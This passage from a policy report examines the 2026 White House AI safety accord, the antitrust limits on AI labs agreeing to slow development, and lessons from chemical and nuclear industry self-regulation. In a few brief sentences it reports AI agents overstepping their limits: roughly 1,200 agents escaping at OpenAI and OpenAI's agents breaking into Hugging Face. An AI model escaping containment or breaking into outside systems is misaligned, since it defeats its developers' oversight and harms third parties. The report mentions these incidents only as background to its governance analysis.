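Each company must designate an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This is useful because an executive eager to release a model will not be the only person who reads a bad audit.

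The accord doesn't define "independent", doesn't require any director to understand AI, and doesn't explicitly give the committee power to stop a release. Directors at Meta and SpaceX may hesitate to overrule a dominant founder. Listed companies usually disclose who sits on their standing committees, so outsiders could often confirm that a committee exists but would rarely learn what it had heard or decided.

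### How does it compare with other standards?

The table sets the accord beside two proposals and two sets of rules that were already in force.

| | White House accord | Hassabis's proposal | Amodei's three steps | EU code (safety chapter) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None; "frontier models" undefined | Benchmark scores | None in the steps themselves; 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's June framework | Normally 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million |
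| Testing before release | Monitoring during training, but no set test | Up to 30 days of review | Evaluators present throughout training | Company assesses the risks and reports to the EU's AI Office | Company publishes a summary of its own risk assessments |
| Publication | None | Not a main element | Evaluators report incidents | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
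| Deadlines | None at signing | Hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026 | Work on standards to start at once | 2 to 15 days to report serious incidents | 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | None | None at first; later, no US release without passing | Left to governments | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation |
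| Limits on speed | None | Held in reserve | Yes | None | None |

The accord is the weakest of the five on almost every point. It compares especially poorly with SB 53 because the largest developers already had to obey that law, which requires companies to publish documents and lets the state punish a company that ignores its own framework.

The accord goes further than California's SB 53 by providing for an outside audit and a board committee, neither of which the law requires. It also adds to what Meta and Nvidia had agreed to, since they never signed the European code.

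A separate voluntary government review partly makes up for the accord's lack of a pre-release test. Officials completed the review's framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. But a company can sign the accord without submitting any model for review.

### Did the least willing company set the terms?

If every company has to consent, we would expect the one that wants the least to determine the result. The accord at first seems to fit this pattern. Zuckerberg drafted it two weeks after arguing that each laboratory could be careful by itself, and it begins with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Advocates of coordination probably wouldn't have written that sentence, but they could have written most of the accord's four layers.

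The accord leaves out several of the supporters' main demands. Hassabis wanted common tests and a federal supervisor. Amodei wanted evaluators with employee-level access, government power to block releases, and limits on the rate of progress. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI asked in its June blueprint for evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a condition on government purchases. The accord clearly includes only the audits, and it does nothing to make their results comparable.

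The Institute had criticised the blueprint because its most important requirements depended on steps it didn't specify. The accord has a worse version of the same defect, because it requires audits before anyone has written a standard for the auditors to apply.

The accord required more than its least careful signatory was already doing. SpaceXAI had the furthest to go, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Its checking team might be entirely new, and its auditor probably would be too. At Google, where it was unclear who could stop a release, a board committee would at least be an obvious body to take on that responsibility.

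Meta had less to change, since it already used some outside evaluators and involved its independent directors in reviewing releases. But the reviewers had asked it for a way to audit its safety framework, so a regular outside check of its controls would be an addition. For Nvidia, which trains models but sells mostly chips, the outside audit was probably the main new requirement.

The accord required almost nothing new of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had promised embedded evaluators two weeks earlier, and OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had previously committed to them.

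As written, the accord requires the most from the companies with the weakest records, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. This is probably because the promises were easy to make. SpaceXAI could accept four duties that sound demanding because it would decide for itself what they meant and face no penalty for falling short. Reluctant companies seem to have limited the accord's precision and enforceability more than the range of subjects it covered.

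The least willing party may have been Trump, who also signed, rather than a company. Earlier that day he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and two other signatories wanted one. Even if Zuckerberg and Huang had agreed, Trump probably would not have signed an accord that limited the pace of development. Meta and Trump wanted similar things, so the text can't show whose preferences mattered more.

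Companies remained free to do more than the accord required. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. On the day of the signing, Altman told CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", a restraint the accord does not mention.

### Was it "a start"?

Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". He also wrote on X that the leaders of every major American laboratory had now committed to several layers of audits and reviews, which he thought should give people more confidence in the technology. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the post.

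He has a point about breadth. The supervised standards body had stalled in August with no members, while Musk and Amodei both signed the accord. xAI had never joined the Biden commitments. The accord's text is weak, but it gives journalists, customers and legislators something to hold SpaceXAI to, and they had very little before.

Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer were absent, so "the whole industry" is an exaggeration. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they accepted that "over time" it might make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord does not specify how often they should meet or whether a majority can adopt a standard over one member's objection. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings themselves could raise antitrust concerns.

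Amodei also called the accord a start, but he seemed to mean that most of the work remained. He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. David Sacks sounded much more satisfied, posting that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. If Congress agrees with Sacks, the accord could ease the pressure on the companies before they have carried it out.

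Academics who spoke to AP were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that reducing the harm would require legal liability, regulation and changes to the competition that pushes developers to make unsafe decisions.

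### What had happened by early December 2026?

Trump suggested on the day of the signing that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He did not name its members or explain how it would work. He also promised to consult the industry and then choose someone to oversee the accord.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group adopted its charter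 in mid-October. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the beginning of February.

The force may have replaced the 10-person committee, since no separate body seems to have appeared. It is an awkward choice to supervise a safety agreement because Trump tasked it with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. If an audit delayed an important American model, that task would conflict with the accord.

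Anthropic gave METR's researchers access in October, and OpenAI presented its November agreement with four outside organisations as a way of fulfilling the accord. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia do not appear to have named auditors under the accord by early December.

Nvidia created a new board committee on 17 November, six days after Huang resigned as chief executive. It has three directors, meets at least quarterly, hears directly from two internal teams and hires outside experts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Sets Up Board Committee To Oversee National Security, Chip Export Controls*. The accord calls for a similar structure, but this committee oversees chip exports and national security rather than model safety.

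#### The December deadlines

The force met the six companies on 3 December, and they agreed to dates for the first time. Nvidia took part, so Huang's departure had not ended its involvement. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Date | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders will be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company discloses |
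| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting |

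Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, because a missed deadline is much easier to notice than a failure to be "robust", and the promise to announce a roadmap is the first commitment that requires a company to tell the public anything.

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The wording about directors is even softer, since each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The order of the dates is also odd, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for those auditors to check. This could work well if the auditors help write the standards, but they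 would then be checking rules they had helped choose.

The deadlines will be hardest for the less prepared companies to meet. Anthropic and OpenAI can meet the December dates largely with what they already have. SpaceXAI would have to show within four weeks that it has a safety team and an auditor.

#### Will the terms become law?

The White House has shown little interest in writing the accord's terms into law. The legislation Trump requested from Congress on the day of the signing would instead make "super intelligence" the legal term for AI.

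A broader bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, had not passed by early December. Crowell & Moring says it contains many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent outside evaluation.

The states have moved faster on audits. Illinois has passed a law requiring them, and California's governor signed laws in the autumn to create a process for validating AI auditors. The accord provides no way for anyone other than the company to decide whether its auditor is good enough, and California's process could eventually help provide one.

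## Does competition law stop developers from agreeing to slow down?

The White House accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly about standards, and competitors who do that have to be careful about what they agree to. American antitrust law gives AI developers wide latitude to cooperate on safety research, testing and incident reports, but very little to agree privately to improve models more slowly, even if every company involved believes that slowing down would save lives.

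### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, the ban would cover many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", without examining each one's effects, because such agreements are so likely to harm customers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output in this category. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, and defendants win most of those cases.

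Both kinds of case require an agreement. OpenAI could pause its own training after the Hugging Face break-in without antitrust risk, because it made that decision alone.

Losing is expensive. Private plaintiffs can collect three times what they lost, and can collect all of it from any one participant. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $240 a year for a chatbot, and an illegal slowdown makes the service worth 5% less. They have lost $120 million, so the companies owe them $360 million. (These numbers are invented.)

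Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement to limit competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that an industry could not argue it was an exception.

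### Standards bodies and petitions

A 2004 federal law gives some protection to organisations that write voluntary standards. Courts have to judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and an organisation that notifies the government of its activities is liable for single damages instead of triple. To qualify, it needs open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so even if SAFA qualified, plaintiffs could still sue Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for triple damages.

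Joint research ventures have similar protection, which Holland & Knight call only partial. It generally doesn't cover a promise to limit members' separate research, and a pacing agreement would require such a promise.

An industry body supervised by the government can be safer from antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange keep fixed commissions, a form of price fixing, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. An AI body modeled on FINRA might get similar immunity if Congress created it. An executive order like the one that stalled in August probably couldn't provide it.

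Companies may also lobby together. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers, however selfish their motives. AI developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a law limiting how fast they develop AI.

Developers can't jointly impose a slowdown to put pressure on Congress. Lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients once refused new cases until the city raised their fees, and in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal outright. Lobbying inside a private standards body is also risky. Makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its code. In 1988 the Court refused them the antitrust immunity that covers lobbying the government, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law.

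### Four possible agreements

#### Sharing incident reports

Sharing incident reports carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covered technical information, such as an attack's signature and how to defend against it, but not prices, output or strategic plans.

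An AI incident report can easily mix safety warnings with commercially sensitive information. Holland & Knight report that about 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents that escaped at OpenAI were running an unreleased research model. Google and Anthropic would have learned a good deal about what OpenAI was building from a full account. An intermediary could remove such details before passing on the report, though sometimes the model's abilities will be the most important part of the warning.

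#### A common pre-release test

Competitors can develop a test together under the rule of reason, particularly if outsiders can see and challenge how it works. The legal risk rises if they also promise not to release a model that fails. The safest arrangement is for each developer to publish its result and decide for itself what to do.

Hassabis's 30-day review is somewhere in between. If the companies all privately promised to wait 30 days, they would be restricting release dates, although a court might accept a short wait if the test needed it. If a government required the wait, the companies would be obeying the law.

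Fear of antitrust enforcement may already limit joint testing. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. Lawfare suggests that they may have worried about how regulators would react to work on unreleased ones. Leaving out unreleased models is a serious limitation, since the worst accidents of 2026 happened during testing.

#### An agreed cap on progress

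A cap is the riskiest of the four because it looks like a restriction on output. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies its competitors. The competitors then pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to make the capability safe.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but a company may well keep going when its rivals do. A formal agreement is more likely to hold, but a court might condemn it outright. Felstead also considers a version in which each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor. These contracts are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

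It is hard to design an agreement that avoids this legal risk, because the clear commitments, inspections and penalties that companies need to trust each other would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement exists.

The danger from frontier AI falls largely on people who never bought the product, and Felstead thinks judges might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by test results. The Supreme Court has also occasionally applied the rule of reason to output limits. It did so in 1984 for college football, because teams have to agree on some rules to have a league at all, but it still struck down the limit on televised games. AI developers would have a weaker argument, since they don't need each other to make their products, so a company's lawyer would have good reason to advise against signing a pause agreement.

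#### Refusing to deal with an outsider

If the members of a pact agree not to rent computing power to any developer that stays out, their agreement is a group boycott, even though each member could usually refuse on its own.

In a similar case in 1961, a manufacturer of gas burners alleged that the American Gas Association had denied it a seal of approval after unfair tests that its competitors influenced, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. The Court has since become less hostile to exclusion in general, but it remains suspicious when a group controls something that a competitor needs. This could easily apply to AI, since Google and SpaceX both rent out computing power.

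Competition law limits how far willing companies can push a reluctant one. A standard has more effect when a company loses something by refusing it, but competitors can't safely agree among themselves to impose that loss. Corporate customers and insurers can each decide independently to require a certificate of compliance, and a government can make it a condition of its contracts.

### European law

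The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, explicitly prohibits agreements that limit or control "technical development." Companies can defend an agreement if it brings progress whose benefits consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. The European Commission also treats standards leniently when anyone can help set them, the process is transparent and compliance is voluntary.

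In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would have a better reason for their agreement, because they would be slowing down to make their products safer. But an American antitrust waiver would not protect them in Europe, where they would still have to show that customers benefited and that nothing less restrictive would work.

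### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs say the companies reached their agreement to slow down largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

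The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their position is close to Zuckerberg's, though Meta is not a party to the case.

They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories, apparently the Pacing the Frontier petition, as an early sign of coordination. But the statement asked governments to support a global slowdown, and companies are legally allowed to lobby for that together.

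The subscribers' claim looks weak on the public evidence. Plaintiffs have to allege facts that suggest an agreement, and four executives can share an opinion without promising each other anything. Amodei described coordination on pace as a future step that would need government support. The subscribers would also have to show that the companies slowed down and that this harmed them, which would be difficult in Google's case because it has kept releasing new models quickly.

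The suit could still affect the negotiations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been discussing safety privately for weeks, and if the case survives, the plaintiffs could demand their messages. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and move its part into private arbitration. In mid-November the judge refused to let it separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

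### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between laboratories or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. Business Today reported that his colleague Chris Lehane also said the three companies could work together on safety without one. He compared their work to cooperation between airlines.

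Altman and Amodei are probably both right, because they want to do different things. OpenAI can write safety cases and monitor its models alone. If Altman's view guides the talks, the companies can discuss test methods, incident reports and evaluators now, and each will set its own pace of development. Amodei also wants a common limit on that pace. According to Holland & Knight, he suggested that companies could limit computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Without legal protection, the companies' lawyers would have reason to keep them from discussing any of these limits.

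A waiver for conversations would let AI companies compare views on a safe pace, but it would not cover a binding promise to keep to that pace. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That request is much larger than the one in Amodei's essay.

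The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue developers, but they can't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Protecting developers from all of these suits would take a statute. The Defense Production Act already offers such protection in some emergencies, by letting companies defend an agreement that the government has sponsored and approved for national defence. President Trump would have to support such an agreement, though, and he has dismissed calls for a slowdown.

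Amodei's November proposal for legal speed limits mostly avoids the competition law problem. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, but he considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

### Officials and antitrust experts

The Justice Department has been more welcoming than the FTC. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said on 17 September that it was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he also said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one.

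Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said two days earlier that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. He has since become a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, so the accord's signatories now deal with him regularly. Mondaq quotes two former officials who also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing law already covered dangerous products, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said it did not prohibit legitimate safety work.

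These statements are reassuring about joint testing and threat reports, but much less so about a cap. Mondaq warns that the 2014 guidance may not settle questions about the pace of development or release dates. The two agencies were rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Mercatus Center urged them to give companies more certainty about standards and safety testing.

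In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The answers were anonymous and the Chamber gave no vote count, so the result is a rough guide to expert opinion.

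The experts disagreed about whether existing law can consider safety. One thought the rule of reason could allow legitimate cooperation. Another replied that courts cannot excuse harm to competition because of other benefits, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, and worried that accepting safety as a justification would invite many others. If the second expert is right, guidance can help companies share information, but it can't protect a cap from private lawsuits.

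One panelist opposed an exemption, arguing that the leading developers had already shown that their incentives did not protect the public. The panelist wanted regulation in advance instead, which is close to what Amodei now proposes.

### Gomez's objection

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". In legal terms, he fears exclusion, because the leaders could choose a standard that suits their own models and is expensive for everyone else. The waiver would take away a smaller company's right to sue. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

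Antitrust history supports the concern about exclusion. Makers of steel conduit once packed a standards vote to keep plastic conduit out of the US National Electrical Code. But Congress could write a waiver that protects the exchange of safety information and leaves companies fully liable for boycotts or for rigging a standard. Cohere could then still sue over the behaviour it fears most. Congress could also require open membership, published minutes and an expiry date.

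A temporary cap on the leaders' progress might even help Cohere. Companies outside the agreement could keep improving their models and catch up, while customers of the leading companies would bear most of the harm. Gomez has more reason to worry if governments or large customers later require everyone to meet the leaders' standard.

Careful drafting does not resolve his complaint that a few companies in one country would decide how fast the technology advances. Antitrust law protects competition and barely addresses who should make that decision. If Congress set the limit, smaller American companies could at least argue against it in public, though a Canadian company would still have no vote.

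## What happened when other industries wrote their own safety rules?

One bad accident at a chemical works or a nuclear plant can ruin the reputation of every company in the industry. American chemical makers and nuclear utilities each wrote their own safety rules in response to a disaster. There is no sign that the chemical makers' programme made its members cut pollution faster in the 1990s. The nuclear utilities, however, set up an inspectorate that could help end a chief executive's career.

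### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. Its members needed to repair their reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

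Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered procedures rather than results. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

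*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. It weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then compared each plant's weighted total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

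The 130 firms that were members in 1990 tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than expected. Over the following years they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in a second test that controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have appeared to pollute more at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

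The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1989, while members kept to about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Membership could also act as a "smoke screen" that made careless companies look careful.

Later research agrees about pollution but not about accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside, after accounting for certain kinds of firm being more likely to join. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another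 statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large.

Both results could be right. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, so the company has reason to follow good advice on preventing one even if nobody checks. Emissions mostly harm the neighbours, so it has less reason to follow advice on those. If this explains the difference, shared advice would do more to prevent AI accidents that hurt a developer's own customers than those that hurt outsiders.

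The association later met critics' demand for outside checks by making third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no such effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. A likely reason is that the certifiers checked management systems, and a plant can have one and still pollute heavily. The White House accord's auditors likewise check a company's controls against the company's own targets.

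### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the utilities that owned American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains that this fear was realistic because the country could generate electricity in other ways, and so could close every reactor after another accident. Banks have less to fear from each other's failures, because governments consider banking essential.

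After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then inspected each of 66 sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent five to six weeks on each inspection, including two on site. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. It cost the utilities about $100 million a year, or roughly $1 million per reactor.

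Once a year INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it during the meeting. A grade of 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" and thought it worked because nobody who runs a large utility wants his peers to see him as a poor performer.

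INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, and its inspectors toned them down because executives worried about who might read them. It now gives a plant's report only to the owner. James Ellis, INPO's chief executive at the time of the spill, said this made discussions more candid. But the public cannot see the reports or the grades, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspectorate funded by the industry can be impartial.

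#### How it gained its force

Embarrassment alone did not get Philadelphia Electric to fix the problems at its Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, and they found that employees had been sleeping on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy them, so INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to shut. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Other utilities took INPO much more seriously afterwards.

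INPO needed the NRC for this because it cannot close a plant itself. They meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. Even so, changing the management at Peach Bottom took more than three years, which would be far too slow for AI.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. The utilities jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It expects its customers to belong to INPO and charges less to insure sites with good grades. A utility could leave INPO if it showed the insurer an equally strict alternative, but none had tried by the time of the commission's report. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that frontier AI needs something similar. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he also reports that Three Mile Island already had an insurer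 when its 1979 accident happened, which is evidence against a simple version of his argument.

#### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors run better than they did in the early 1970s, when they produced less than 50% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year. By 2010 the figure was almost 91%. The risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after the Three Mile Island accident than before it, and fell most at the plants that had been least reliable. No American reactor has had a comparable accident since.

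It is much harder to show that INPO was the cause. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare, as there were in the chemical industry. Output had also been rising before INPO existed. Taylor and Wolak list several other changes that came after the accident:

- The NRC tightened its own oversight.
- Mergers and management contracts reduced the number of companies operating reactors from 45 in 1995 to 25.
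- Some states began to pay owners more for keeping their plants running.
- Wholesale electricity markets rewarded high output too.

The lack of another meltdown is only limited evidence that INPO worked. If INPO had achieved nothing and the country could have expected one such accident every 30 years on average, there would still have been about a 21% chance of none in the 47 years since. INPO probably did help, given what happened at Peach Bottom and the improvement at the worst plants, but nobody can say by how much.

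### Film ratings and FINRA

Hollywood studios had a different purpose when they introduced ratings in 1968, according to Kaufman (2026) in *The Film Industry Needs an AI Rating System*. They wanted to escape an older code that resembled censorship and to win back a changing audience. Ratings let them make films for adults while warning parents. Kaufman thinks the system served that purpose, although it treated sex and violence inconsistently and unfairly burdened independent film-makers. Developers of open-weight models fear a similar burden from a body run by large companies.

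FINRA deals with brokers who cheat or mislead their customers. Congress first authorized such a body in 1938, when there were far too many brokers for federal officials to watch alone. FINRA can police a large industry because membership is compulsory and the SEC backs it. Neither model was designed, as INPO was, to prevent a rare disaster that harms people outside the industry.

### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

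In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that successful programmes tend to have a threat of regulation or outside pressure behind them, impartial checks on whether members comply, and a forum for revising the rules.

| Condition | Chemical makers in the 1990s | Nuclear utilities | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
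| Few firms | 160 members in an industry of about 1,500 firms | 26 utilities in 2011 | Six signed the White House accord |
| Visible accidents | Bhopal, but few people noticed routine emissions | Three Mile Island | Several break-ins, with limited damage |
| A credible threat of law | Environmental laws, but no regulator enforcing the codes | A regulator that can close a plant | Weak in Washington, stronger in some states and Europe |
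| Outside inspection | Not required | Every two years by INPO, and separately by the NRC | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI; all six promised to hire auditors by 31 December |
| Power to expel | Never used | Leaving would put insurance at risk | None in the accord |

AI developers' main advantage in coordinating is that there are few of them. A dozen chief executives could fit in one room, and Zuckerberg needed only about a week to gather signatures for the accord. But the nuclear utilities also barely competed with each other. Regulators set their prices, so a utility had little to gain from taking a risk that its neighbour refused, whereas an AI developer that takes such a risk might win the market.

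New companies could also weaken a safety body by staying out of it, even if all the established ones support it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that INPO now has this problem. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, backed by Sam Altman and Meta, said it hoped to join.

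AI accidents have been visible enough to start negotiations, but they haven't made each company's prospects depend on how the others behave. The Three Mile Island accident helped stop the American nuclear industry from growing for three decades. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the other developers kept releasing models, and the president still opposed limits on them. Developers would have more reason to police each other if they expected the public to punish all of them for one company's failure.

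The threat of law is the weakest point. Trump has called warnings about AI's dangers a hoax, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026). The federal government can act against a developer, as it did in June when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. But nobody had written down in advance what would trigger such action, so a standards body could not use it the way the NRC's power was used at Peach Bottom. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are more predictable, though California's fines are trivial for these companies.

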